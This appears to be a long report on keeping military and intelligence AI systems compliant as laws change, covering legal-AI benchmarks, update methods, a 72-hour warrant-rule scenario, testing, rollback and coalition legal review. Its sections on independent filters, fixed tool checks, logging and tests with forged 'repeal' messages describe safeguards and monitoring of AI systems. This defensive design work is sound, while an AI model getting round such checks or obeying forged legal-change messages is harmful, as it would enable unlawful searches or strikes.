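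The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval from a database of old and current statutes. For retrieval, software read the date from the question, excluded every version of the law not in force on that date, and gave the model relevant sections from the rest. The table shows how often an AI grader gave full marks on the 115 questions. A legal expert who scored a sample of the answers largely agreed with the grader.

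| Model and setting | Right outcome | Right reasoning | Right version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory alone | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date-filtered retrieval | 87% | 51% | 70% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory alone | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date-filtered retrieval | 83% | 50% | 75% |

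The retrieval rows come from a search for sections similar in meaning to the question. Letting the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents worked about as well, but accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions. The search method therefore seems to matter less than the date filter.

The first column overstates the models' legal ability because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which guessing would get right half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases from memory but never gave fully correct reasoning. Even with retrieval, only about half the answers had fully correct reasoning. For example, a model could decide that the tenant's email was valid simply because it overlooked the rule on form. In a surveillance system, a model that refuses an unlawful search for the wrong reason may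 well allow the next one.

The models also rarely signalled that their knowledge might be out of date. Their instructions were to decline when they lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times when answering from memory, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

Web search was less reliable than the curated database, particularly on questions governed by an older version of the law. On the simpler of these questions, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct outcomes from 35% to 64%, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than with no search. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues think this is because search engines favour recent pages, which usually carry the current text of the law.

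### When the older law governs

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, on 1 January 2021. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the old law, for example to a guarantee given in 2016. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the Code. They removed the court's reasoning and asked nine models which provisions applied. To save money, they drew 100 cases from each half and repeated this four times instead of testing the models on every judgment.

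They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's citations with the court's:

score = provisions cited by both in the same version ÷ provisions cited by either

If the court cited two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model cited one of them but gave the Civil Code counterpart of the other, the score is 1/2.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the Code and below 0.25 on cases governed by the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 0.82 and 0.01. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code to a case under the old law.

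The models had most of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when they read a case. In a separate multiple-choice test, they correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when each law applies.

Huang and colleagues then added either a short or a long hint to the instructions. In the short hint, they told the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively. In the long hint, they also summarized the Chinese rules on retroactivity. The table gives scores on old-law cases for some of the models.

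| Model and mode | No hint | Short hint | Long hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

A reminder takes almost no effort to add and helped most models a great deal, but it barely helped Claude Opus 4.6 and made one small model worse. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the old prompt will still work. Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on cases governed by the older law, so their results don't rule out that a reminder to consider older law might lead a model to apply it where the new law governs.

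Newer models do better than earlier ones when given no hints. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 on old-law cases at medium effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 at maximum effort. Both still scored around 0.7 on new-law cases, so the gap is smaller but remains. More reasoning does not reliably help, since GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score fell to 0.33 at maximum effort.

Some of these errors would do no harm, because the Code kept much of the older statutes' content, and the score counts a citation to the wrong version as an error even if the rule is the same. In *NitiBench+*, a Thai study, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 models the correct section of a statute, either as it stood when a court decided the case or as it stands today. On a ten-point scale, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower with the current text where the rule itself had changed, and no lower where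 only the wording had changed.

An average loss of half a point can still include complete reversals. In one 2014 case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the law then in force did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model given the current section awarded the sister the money.

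### Memorized dates and supplied rulings

Models calculate with dates much better than they recall the history of a statute. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best score was 61%. GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in a case 98% of the time, but turning on its reasoning mode didn't help it identify the right version of a statute.

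In about 85% of the wrong answers, the model named the right statute but omitted its version or gave the wrong one. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 omitted the version less often but made up a version more often. A model can compare two dates accurately once it has them, so the system should supply a rule's dates from the specification rather than rely on the model's memory.

A model can misread a legal document even when it is given the right one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later opinion and had to identify what it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on rulings since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882.

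They also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs. The models tested date from mid-2025, and later ones may read long opinions better. Still, a maintainer who adds a ruling such as *Chatrie* should load a lawyer's short statement of the holding and attach the full opinion for reference.

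These experiments all concern legal research on subjects such as tenancy, tax, contracts and precedent. None tested whether a model would carry out a military order or search an intelligence database, and most of the models used have since been replaced. The percentages are therefore little help in estimating how often a current military system would go wrong. The same causes of error probably affect military systems, because any model's training stops at some date. A model's memory may be an even poorer guide to rules of engagement and classified procedures, which rarely appear in public training text.

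### Retrieval from a dated library

The most effective fix in these experiments was to give the model a library of every version of each rule, with its start and end dates. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested this on the French tax code, where one article has had 94 versions. They asked eleven models for rates and thresholds that applied on past dates. On average, the models answered 3.0% of the questions correctly from memory, 2.7% with a library of current law, and 98.3% with a library of all versions.

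The two low figures are partly due to how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped every question that any of the models had answered from memory, and kept almost none whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, although most of the questions named the relevant article, which made it easier to find. The result shows that once software has picked the right version, models can nearly always read a number from it. Judging whether a search is lawful is harder. The best model in the Thai study could search the law in force at the time, and it scored 7.78 out of 10 on questions from real court cases.

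An ordinary search engine struggles with old versions because it ranks texts by how closely their meaning matches the question. Two versions of a tax article may differ only in "25%" and "28%", so they match equally well. The system therefore has to filter by date before it ranks anything. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) requires a system asked for a provision on a given date to return the text in force that day or state that there was none. If asked for Section 702 as of 2007, the system should state that there was no text in force, because Congress enacted the section in 2008.

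The library should also store each section's versions separately. If it holds a full copy of a statute for every amendment, a search returns many near-identical copies, and neither the model nor a reviewer can easily identify what changed.

A date filter works only if the software uses the right date. The German experiment extracted the date from the question with a simple text pattern. But a contract dispute may involve a signature in 2019, a missed payment in 2021 and a lawsuit in 2023, and Huang and colleagues point out that a date filter cannot determine which of these events decides the applicable law. A lawyer can settle much of this in advance in the "acts covered" field. If the entry for a warrant rule covers "searches run on or after 1 July", the software can use the date of the search and ignore when the agency collected the message.

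The model also has to consult the library. Of the 33 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked, 27 did better when they could search Thai law, and six did worse. For the most important rules, the system can fetch the entry automatically with every relevant request, so the model can't skip the lookup.

A new entry in the library takes effect with the next request, without any change to the model. Building the library takes the most work, because someone has to recover the old versions and their dates. The speed is also a weakness, because a false entry would take effect just as quickly.

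### Changing the model itself

A developer can instead train the model further on the text of the revised law and examples of correct answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, is a well-known method for training from a written specification. The model learns the text of a safety policy during training and recalls it when reasoning about a request. Because the policy is not in the prompt, the model must be trained again before it can recall a revised rule.

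Further training is a slow way to make a change with a near deadline. Kolt and colleagues note that it can cost far more than changing a prompt or a filter. Usually only the developer's staff can do it, so an agency that rents a proprietary model would have to ask the developer for every amendment. Training can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so the whole model needs testing again.

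New training can also overwrite what the model learned earlier, which is a particular problem in law. A model trained on the 2026 surveillance rules may get worse at judging a search from 2024. Prior and colleagues describe a proposed remedy called LexTempus, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains small add-on modules for different legal periods. Software then picks the module that fits the question. This keeps the older knowledge available, but a new module still needs examples of the new law, and few exist in the first days after a statute passes.

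It makes more sense to train a model to check dates than to teach it each amendment, because the habit of checking does not go out of date when a legislature amends a statute. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes an agent for Chinese legal research that was rewarded for correctly answering questions tied to particular dates. It learned to put dates in its search queries without being directly taught how to search. On one set of questions, it wrote 502 such queries, while comparable agents wrote between 97 and 227, and its temporal consistency improved by 58% to 80%. Huang and colleagues make a similar recommendation based on the effect of their hints.

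Model editing is meant to change a single stored fact without retraining. An engineer finds the weights (the numbers inside the model) that most influence a statement such as "the 2002 Iraq authorization is in force" and adjusts them so that the model completes the statement differently. An edit can take minutes of computing time, but it requires access to the weights.

Model editing is poorly suited to legal changes because a legal change is seldom a single fact. After the repeal, the model should answer that the authorization is no longer in force, that it was in force in 2020, and that an order relying on it has lost its basis. An edit that corrects the first answer may leave the third unchanged or make the second wrong. Many edits can also interfere with each other and with unrelated knowledge. The legal experiments above did not test editing, so a maintainer has little reason to prefer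 editing to a dated library.

### Written rules at run time and separate filters

An operator can put the new rule in the system prompt, where a lawyer can read exactly what the model receives. A few urgent rules fit easily, but hundreds of dated entries would divide the model's attention, so a large specification still needs a library. The Chinese hints also show that a model may only partly follow an instruction that conflicts with behavior learned in training.

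In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read an operator's written policy together with a piece of content and decide whether the content breaks the policy. The operator can change the policy without retraining the models. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on a machine with no connection to OpenAI.

A model of this kind usually works as a separate filter, which can catch errors the main model tends to make. The filter gives less protection if both models rely on the same incomplete records. Shah and colleagues asked AI checkers whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it also received an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine.

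Warning the checkers that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three of the four models, but it also caused more false alarms. Internet standards are simpler than statutes, since one document often replaces another outright. Even so, an operator could sensibly give the filter each entry along with its last-checked date from the watch list.

The most dependable filter for an action may be one that doesn't use a language model. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system should need the same legal approvals as a person before it can use a sensitive tool. If the law requires a warrant, the search tool can reject any request for a citizen's messages that lacks a valid warrant number. This works regardless of what the model has learned about the law. It fails if the tool can't identify a phone number as a citizen's, or if the legal test requires judgment, such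 as whether expected harm to civilians is excessive.

### Comparing the routes

The table compares the routes for an operator who already has the necessary software. The times are rough estimates, measured from when a lawyer approves the entry, and exclude testing.

| Route | Time | Cost of each change | Main side effect | On a device with no connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Weeks or longer | High | May weaken knowledge of older law or change other behaviour | Someone must deliver and install a new model |
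| Editing stored facts | Hours to days | Low, with access to the weights | May leave related answers wrong | Someone must deliver and install the edited weights |
| Dated library | Minutes to hours | Low once the library exists | The model may use the wrong date or ignore the entry | Works from a local copy; new entries arrive by hand |
| Rule in the system prompt | Minutes | Very low | The model may follow its training instead | Works; new text arrives by hand |
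| Separate filter | Minutes for a fixed check, longer for a retrained one | Low to moderate | May block lawful requests or miss reworded ones | Works locally; new checks arrive by hand |

For most changes, an operator should combine a library of dated entries with a short instruction to check the dates, and add a fixed check on any tool that could cause serious harm. Further training can follow with the next regular model release.

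A disconnected device can use any of these routes, but only after someone physically brings it the update. File size then matters, because a library entry is a page of text, while a new model may take up many gigabytes and need hours of installation and testing in the field. The devices may also run smaller models, and in the Chinese test of statute versions, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, named the right version only 40% of the time.

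Long reasoning can be a problem on limited hardware too. Li and colleagues capped the length of each response, and on nearly a quarter of their questions about legal deadlines, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on reached the cap before giving an answer. Step-by-step guidance written with legal experts let it perform about as well with responses 35% to 70% shorter. Similar guidance for the most important rules would help a device that can't be updated often.

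The operator can also load a change before it takes effect. The French library already contains articles that take effect as late as 2031. If a legislature passes a rule in March that takes effect in July, a ship leaving port in May can carry both the old and new versions, and its system can switch to the new one on the right day. The system needs a reliable clock and should warn its user if the clock has been reset or has drifted. It also needs a way to cancel the switch, since a court may suspend the new rule while the ship is at sea.

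As a fallback for legal changes that nobody could foresee, the operator can give each sensitive permission an expiry date, after which the device stops using the permission unless an update has confirmed it. This is reasonable for searching a citizen's messages, where a refusal usually causes only delay, but it would be dangerous for a system that intercepts incoming missiles, because an expired permission could leave a ship undefended.

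### A change that takes effect in 72 hours

Suppose a legislature passes an act at noon on Tuesday that requires analysts, from noon on Friday, to get a warrant before searching intercepted messages for a citizen's name. An intelligence agency uses an AI system on its classified cloud and a smaller version on a laptop at a remote listening post with no data connection. The next supply flight reaches the post in nine days.

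On the cloud system, further training would take too long, and editing one fact would not produce a rule with a start time. The agency should use the library, the prompt and a check on the search tool:

- **Tuesday:** a lawyer writes the entry. It covers every search run from noon on Friday, including searches of messages that the agency collected earlier.
- **Wednesday:** an engineer adds the entry to the library and gives the old rule an end time without deleting it. The system prompt gets one more sentence, telling the model to apply the rule in force when a search runs.
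- **Thursday:** the engineer sets the search tool to reject any search for a citizen's name without a warrant number from noon on Friday, and the agency tests all the changes together.

If an analyst schedules a search on Thursday to run on Saturday, the tool has to check for a warrant when the search runs, because the new rule will govern it by then. An auditor who asks the following week about a search run on Thursday morning should still get the old rule. If the tests fail and the engineer can't fix the problem by noon on Friday, the agency should turn off searches for citizens' names until the fix is ready.

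The update can't reach the laptop in time, so the agency has to contact the people using it. Headquarters can radio the officer in charge with an order to stop these searches from noon on Friday. The act binds the officer even if the laptop still allows the searches. The laptop should have a control that lets the officer switch off this one function without new software, but that control should not let anyone enable a search that the specification forbids.

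If the radio is down as well, only an earlier precaution by the agency can help. A permission that expired after two days without an update would have stopped the searches in time, but it would also have disabled them for most of the time between supply flights. An agency that rarely needs such searches at remote posts would do better to leave the function off these laptops and send the requests to headquarters.

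The laptop would be a smaller problem if the act had abolished a warrant requirement. It would refuse some searches that had become lawful, and the supply flight could bring the new rule six days after it took effect. That delay would be acceptable for a new permission, but not for a new duty such as deleting certain messages by Friday. A laptop still following the old rule would leave those messages in place, so the officer would have to delete them by hand to keep the agency from breaking the law.

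## Testing an update, releasing it and reversing it

The intelligence agency in the 72-hour example has one day to test its new warrant rule. If a tester asks only whether analysts need a warrant from noon on Friday, a "yes" shows little about whether the system applies the rule correctly. The system could still wrongly apply it to last month's searches or require warrants for foreigners' messages.

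### The test set for one legal change

The table shows the five groups of tests that the agency needs, with one example of each.

| Group | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the effective date | An auditor asks whether a search for a citizen's name on Thursday at 10:00 needed a warrant | No |
| After the effective date | An analyst without a warrant asks for the same search on Friday at 14:00 | Refuse |
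| Straddling the date | An analyst without a warrant asks on Saturday to search messages collected in 2024 for a citizen's name | Refuse, because the date of the search decides |
| Nearby rules | An analyst asks on Saturday to search for a foreigner's phone number | Run the search, as before |
| False changes | A message on Monday, supposedly from headquarters, claims that the legislature has repealed the act | Keep the rule and report the message |

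The first two groups work best as pairs of cases that differ only in their dates. Shah and colleagues used such pairs in the pilot for their experiment on automated checkers. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, would have looked reliable in a test with only the later dates, because it objected to 42 of 48 answers that cited a replaced internet standard, close to the leading models' rate. But it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same standards on earlier dates, when the citations were still correct.

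Test cases that straddle the time a rule changes can expose gaps in the rule. If a search starts at 11:58 on Friday and finishes at 12:06, an entry that covers "searches run from noon" doesn't make clear whether that search needs a warrant. A lawyer has to fix the entry before anyone can score the answer.

False changes should take several forms, such as a claim from an impatient senior officer, a forged statute, or a genuine news report that one chamber has voted for repeal, as the House did in 2019 with the Iraq authorization. This group also needs a few real changes that arrive through the dated library. Without them, a system that ignored every change would pass.

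The tester should score the reason for each answer as well as the outcome. In the pilot, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the citations, it objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for just 11.

### Why each side of the date needs its own score

If the agency draws its test cases from real requests, most will concern present acts and fall under the new law. Suppose 95% do. A model that is right on 80% of new-law cases and 10% of old-law cases, a gap like the one in the Chinese experiment, gets this overall score:

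0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5%

Another model that is right on 76% of the old-law cases and 76% of the new-law cases has a combined score of 76%, which ranks it below a model that is nearly always wrong about the old law. If the test had equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, the model that is weak on the old law would score 45% and the other would still score 76%.

Even a balanced average can hide a complete failure in a small group, such as the false changes. The agency should set a minimum score for each of the five groups and hold back the release if any group falls short.

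### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

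A 1% limit may still be too high. If analysts make 10,000 requests a year that the system should refuse, a 1% failure rate means 100 unlawful searches a year.

The calculation also assumes that each trial tells the tester something new, which is rarely true of test prompts. A tester in a hurry might write ten scenarios and produce 30 versions of each by changing names and places. If the model misreads a scenario, it will probably fail most of the 30 versions. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

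n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 prompts, 30 versions per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19. Zero failures would then support only a failure rate below about 15%. If the versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, the tester has ten trials and a limit of 26%. When every prompt passes, the results can't reveal the correlation, so it is safer to count scenarios than prompts.

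Rerunning the same prompts adds little information. When Shah and colleagues repeated a block of 72 prompts, 30 replies changed, but the number of outdated citations the model detected changed by only one. They counted each pair of old and new standards once, however many prompts they had built from it.

The agency can't write 300 separate scenarios for every group in a day, but it can reduce the need for them by leaving as much as possible to the fixed check on the search tool. That check is ordinary code, which an engineer can read and test one second before noon, one second after, and with a missing, expired or invented warrant number. Only the decisions the model makes itself, such as recognizing that a nickname belongs to a citizen, then need large samples.

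### Automated checkers and missing amendments

To score hundreds of answers by the evening, the agency would probably use a second model and give it the main system's record of amendments. The experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how much a gap in that record can matter.

They took 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced and, for each one, wrote an answer that cited it as current. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The checkers also saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, except for any sentence in the abstracts that said the new one replaced the old. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each checker caught.

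| Checker | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every checker did worse with the record than without it, and this happened again when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. In 75 of the 77 misses, the checker flagged no problem of any kind. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not bring any checker back to its earlier level.

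Claude's improvement with the warning was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The false alarms that came with the warning involved standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these with the record alone, but eight of 48 with the warning. The warned checkers seem to have gone back to judging from the texts rather than weighing the texts against the record.

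Each of these internet standards replaced an older one entirely, whereas legislatures often amend a few words of a statute and leave the rest in force. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, which made the replacements easier to spot. Shah and colleagues also tried Indian rooftop-solar regulations, but their answer key failed their own quality checks, so they drew no conclusions from it.

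With a complete record, the checkers caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup without a language model would have caught all 48. The agency therefore learns little by testing its checker with a correct record. It should instead delete the new warrant entry from the checker's copy of the record, supply the text of the act, and see whether the checker still objects to a warrantless search.

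### When an update to a weapon needs a new legal review

The same kind of update may need a legal review before release if it is made to a targeting system rather than a message-search tool, which is not a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. States considered and rejected an international body for these reviews while drafting the protocol in the 1970s, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, so each state does its own. The United States is not a party to the protocol but also reviews its weapons, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026).

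Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and does not mention software updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads it broadly. Its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, which is not binding on states, calls for a review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function, or modifies one that has already passed a review. The guide also calls for a review when a state joins a treaty that may affect the legality of a weapon it already has, even if the weapon has not changed.

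Recent writers on AI weapons mostly look at what an update does. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that an update that changes how a system selects or engages targets can make the system new for the purposes of Article 36. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, treats the review as a two-way process that can also help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully. If the review has that purpose, a change in the conditions for lawful use makes its advice outdated, even if the targeting software is the same.

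The main objection to frequent reviews is that they take time. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognize them. Forces might need to update their targeting software within hours, and the enemy could then change the disguise. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes learning from reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after their first review.

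The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a new senior review of a previously approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and it exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected.

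The directive's separate requirement for legal reviews is broader, covering the "modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons even when the difference is not substantial. A legal review can therefore be necessary even when a senior review is not. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must also undergo appropriate testing to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. These rules date from January 2023, and the update ordered in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) may change them.

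None of these tests depends on whether an engineer changed the model or the written rules, and there is little reason they should. Adding fuel trucks to a drone's permitted targets with one new line in a prompt changes the weapon more than correcting a citation in every file. Because retraining can have unintended effects, reviewers should treat a retrained model as a modification until tests show otherwise. For urgent updates, they could approve a defined range of changes in advance, such as new images of tank types already on the target list, and require a fresh review for anything outside it.

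ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a US memo on counter-drone weapons bars military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Under the memo, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Ten days would still be too long for a law that takes effect in 72 hours, so the operator would have to switch off the affected function until the review was complete. The memo was signed on 28 September 2026, and Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

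### Releasing the update

Software companies often release an update to a few users first, but the agency can't do that with the warrant rule after the deadline at noon on Friday, because any analyst still using the old version could run unlawful searches. Instead, on Thursday, after the tests and the required sign-off, the system can run the new rule in the background on real requests and record which ones it would have refused, while still using the old rule to allow or refuse them. If the new rule would have blocked hundreds of searches for foreigners, the engineers have a day to find the mistake.

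A loosening change can reach users gradually after its effective date, but a tightening change has to reach all of them by then.

Each copy of the system needs the exact time and time zone of the switch. An overseas post must switch when it is noon in the place the act specifies. The operator also has to clear stored answers, or the system could reuse Thursday's "no warrant needed" on Saturday. Open conversations have the same problem, because their text may already contain the old rule. The simplest solution is to close them at noon and start new ones.

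The operator then has to confirm that every copy has changed. Each copy should report a fingerprint of its rules, a short code computed from the contents of the files. The prompt, library, model and filter should share one version number, so that a copy with a new filter and an old prompt doesn't count as updated. A correct fingerprint shows only that the files are there, so each copy should also answer a few test requests that cover dates before and after the legal change takes effect.

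If 396 of 400 copies confirm the change, the other four can still undermine it, because an analyst refused by one copy could try the same search on another. The operator should cut those four off from the message database until they report the new version. Copies also pass work to each other, so an outdated copy could approve a search that an updated one then carries out. The search tool should therefore check the rule itself instead of relying on a copy's approval.

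For every decision, the system should log the time, the request, the versions of the model and rules, the entries it retrieved, and the result. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires part of this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That record does not show which version of a rule the finished program applied to a particular decision.

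Someone also has to read the logs. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Reversing an update without reversing the law

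Suppose the agency discovers on Monday that the new filter is also blocking searches for which analysts have valid warrants. Restoring Wednesday's version, the usual repair for a faulty release, would let analysts run unlawful searches again because that version has no warrant requirement. If Friday's release also contained a new limit on how long the agency may keep records, restoring Wednesday's version would remove that limit too.

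The agency should be able to restore the old software without restoring the old rules. Before each release, it should prepare a fallback that combines the previous model and filter with the current library, and test it, because the older software may not be able to read a new kind of entry. If no fallback works, the agency should turn off searches for citizens' names and send urgent requests to a person who can check the warrant.

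Restoring the earlier rules is correct when the legal update itself was a mistake. If someone loaded a bill that never became law, for example, the previous rule was in force all along. The maintainer should restore that rule in a new version and keep the mistaken version on file. The maintainer can then use the log to find which requests the system wrongly refused or allowed in the meantime.

A court can also suspend a law after the system has switched to it. Suppose a warrant requirement takes effect on Friday, and a judge stays it at 15:00 the following Wednesday while an appeal proceeds. The maintainer should not simply restore the old version, because it contains no record that the requirement applied from Friday to Wednesday. Instead, the maintainer should add a dated entry for the stay, naming the court, the people and places it covers, and the event that would end it. An auditor can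 then see that a search on Monday needed a warrant, unless the court's order also changes the law for earlier acts.

This stay doesn't need an urgent release. It removes the duty to get a warrant but doesn't forbid the agency from getting one, so the system can keep asking for warrants while a lawyer reads the order. A release would be urgent if a court stayed a new law that had abolished a warrant requirement, because the old requirement would normally return at once and the operator would have to stop warrantless searches immediately.

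The stay may also end suddenly. The maintainer should keep the suspended rule loaded and tested, so the system can apply it again within minutes of a lawyer confirming that the stay has ended. The log should mark every search analysts run without a warrant during the stay, because the appeal court's decision may affect whether the agency can keep or use the results.

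## Running one AI system for allies bound by different laws

The intelligence agency in the 72-hour example had one legislature to follow, but an alliance that shares an AI planning assistant has many. Its members have also joined different treaties and interpret the ones they share differently. As a result, an officer from one country may lawfully request a plan that would make an ally's officer guilty of a crime.

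Legal interoperability is the ability of allied forces to work together effectively while each obeys its own law. *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations* (Zwanenburg, 2014) explains how coalitions achieved it before they had AI systems to share. Most of the difficulties it describes would also arise with a shared assistant.

### Caveats and the red card

No central authority decides which law applies to a coalition, so each state decides for its own troops. In the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, some states considered themselves parties to an armed conflict from early on. Germany accepted that it was a party only in February 2010, and only for the north, where its soldiers were. The difference mattered because soldiers have far less authority to use force outside an armed conflict.

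States that agree there is a conflict can still disagree about which targets are lawful. The United States treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as exports that pay for its army, as military objectives. Many of its allies accept only objects that contribute to the fighting itself. In a dispute that became public in January 2009, NATO's top commander in Europe, the American general John Craddock, authorized direct attacks on drug producers in Afghanistan without evidence that each was a military objective. Egon Ramms, the German general whose command oversaw the mission, reportedly considered this a violation of the law of war. Several other states objected too, and NATO withdrew the guidance.

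Coalitions usually handle differences in their members' laws by agreeing on broad rules of engagement and letting each state attach caveats, which limit how the coalition's commander may use that state's forces. Germany could accept rules for Afghanistan that permitted acts lawful only in an armed conflict, because its caveats kept its own troops from carrying them out. The commander's staff keep a matrix of every state's caveats.

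A national officer known as the red card holder checks a proposed task against the state's caveats and can refuse it. Zwanenburg illustrates this with an invented case based partly on events in Afghanistan. Two F-16 pilots fire on insurgents attacking an allied convoy. The soldier directing them from the ground then asks them to bomb a house where a drug trafficker who finances the insurgents is hiding. The lead pilot calls headquarters and asks whether the red card holder is involved. Headquarters refuses permission and sends two A-10 aircraft to bomb the house instead.

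The pilots can see little from 16,000 feet and depend on the soldier's description, but their state is still responsible for what they bomb. If the target is lawful for the soldier's state but not for theirs, the pilots' state can be responsible even if nobody was at fault. Zwanenburg compares the soldier to an extra sensor for the pilot. An AI assistant that recommends a target has much the same role, so an officer can't answer a legal objection by saying that the alliance's system approved the strike.

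This arrangement suits AI badly for two reasons. A red card holder can study a handful of difficult tasks a day, but an assistant might propose hundreds. Caveats are also classified, so a company maintaining the assistant may not be allowed to read the rules it is supposed to load.

### When helping an ally breaks the law

Caveats mostly limit what a state's own forces do, but much of a planning assistant's output helps someone else act, which raises another problem.

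The general rule, in Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, is that a state is responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been unlawful for the helper. The UN's International Law Commission adopted the articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated Article 16 as customary law. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Zwanenburg follows the commentary, but lawyers still dispute whether knowledge alone is enough.

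Article 16 applies only when the act would be unlawful for both states, which leaves large gaps. Suppose Germany gives the United States coordinates for an attack with cluster munitions, which German forces may not use. The United States has not joined the treaty banning them, so if the attack is otherwise lawful, there is no American violation for Germany to assist.

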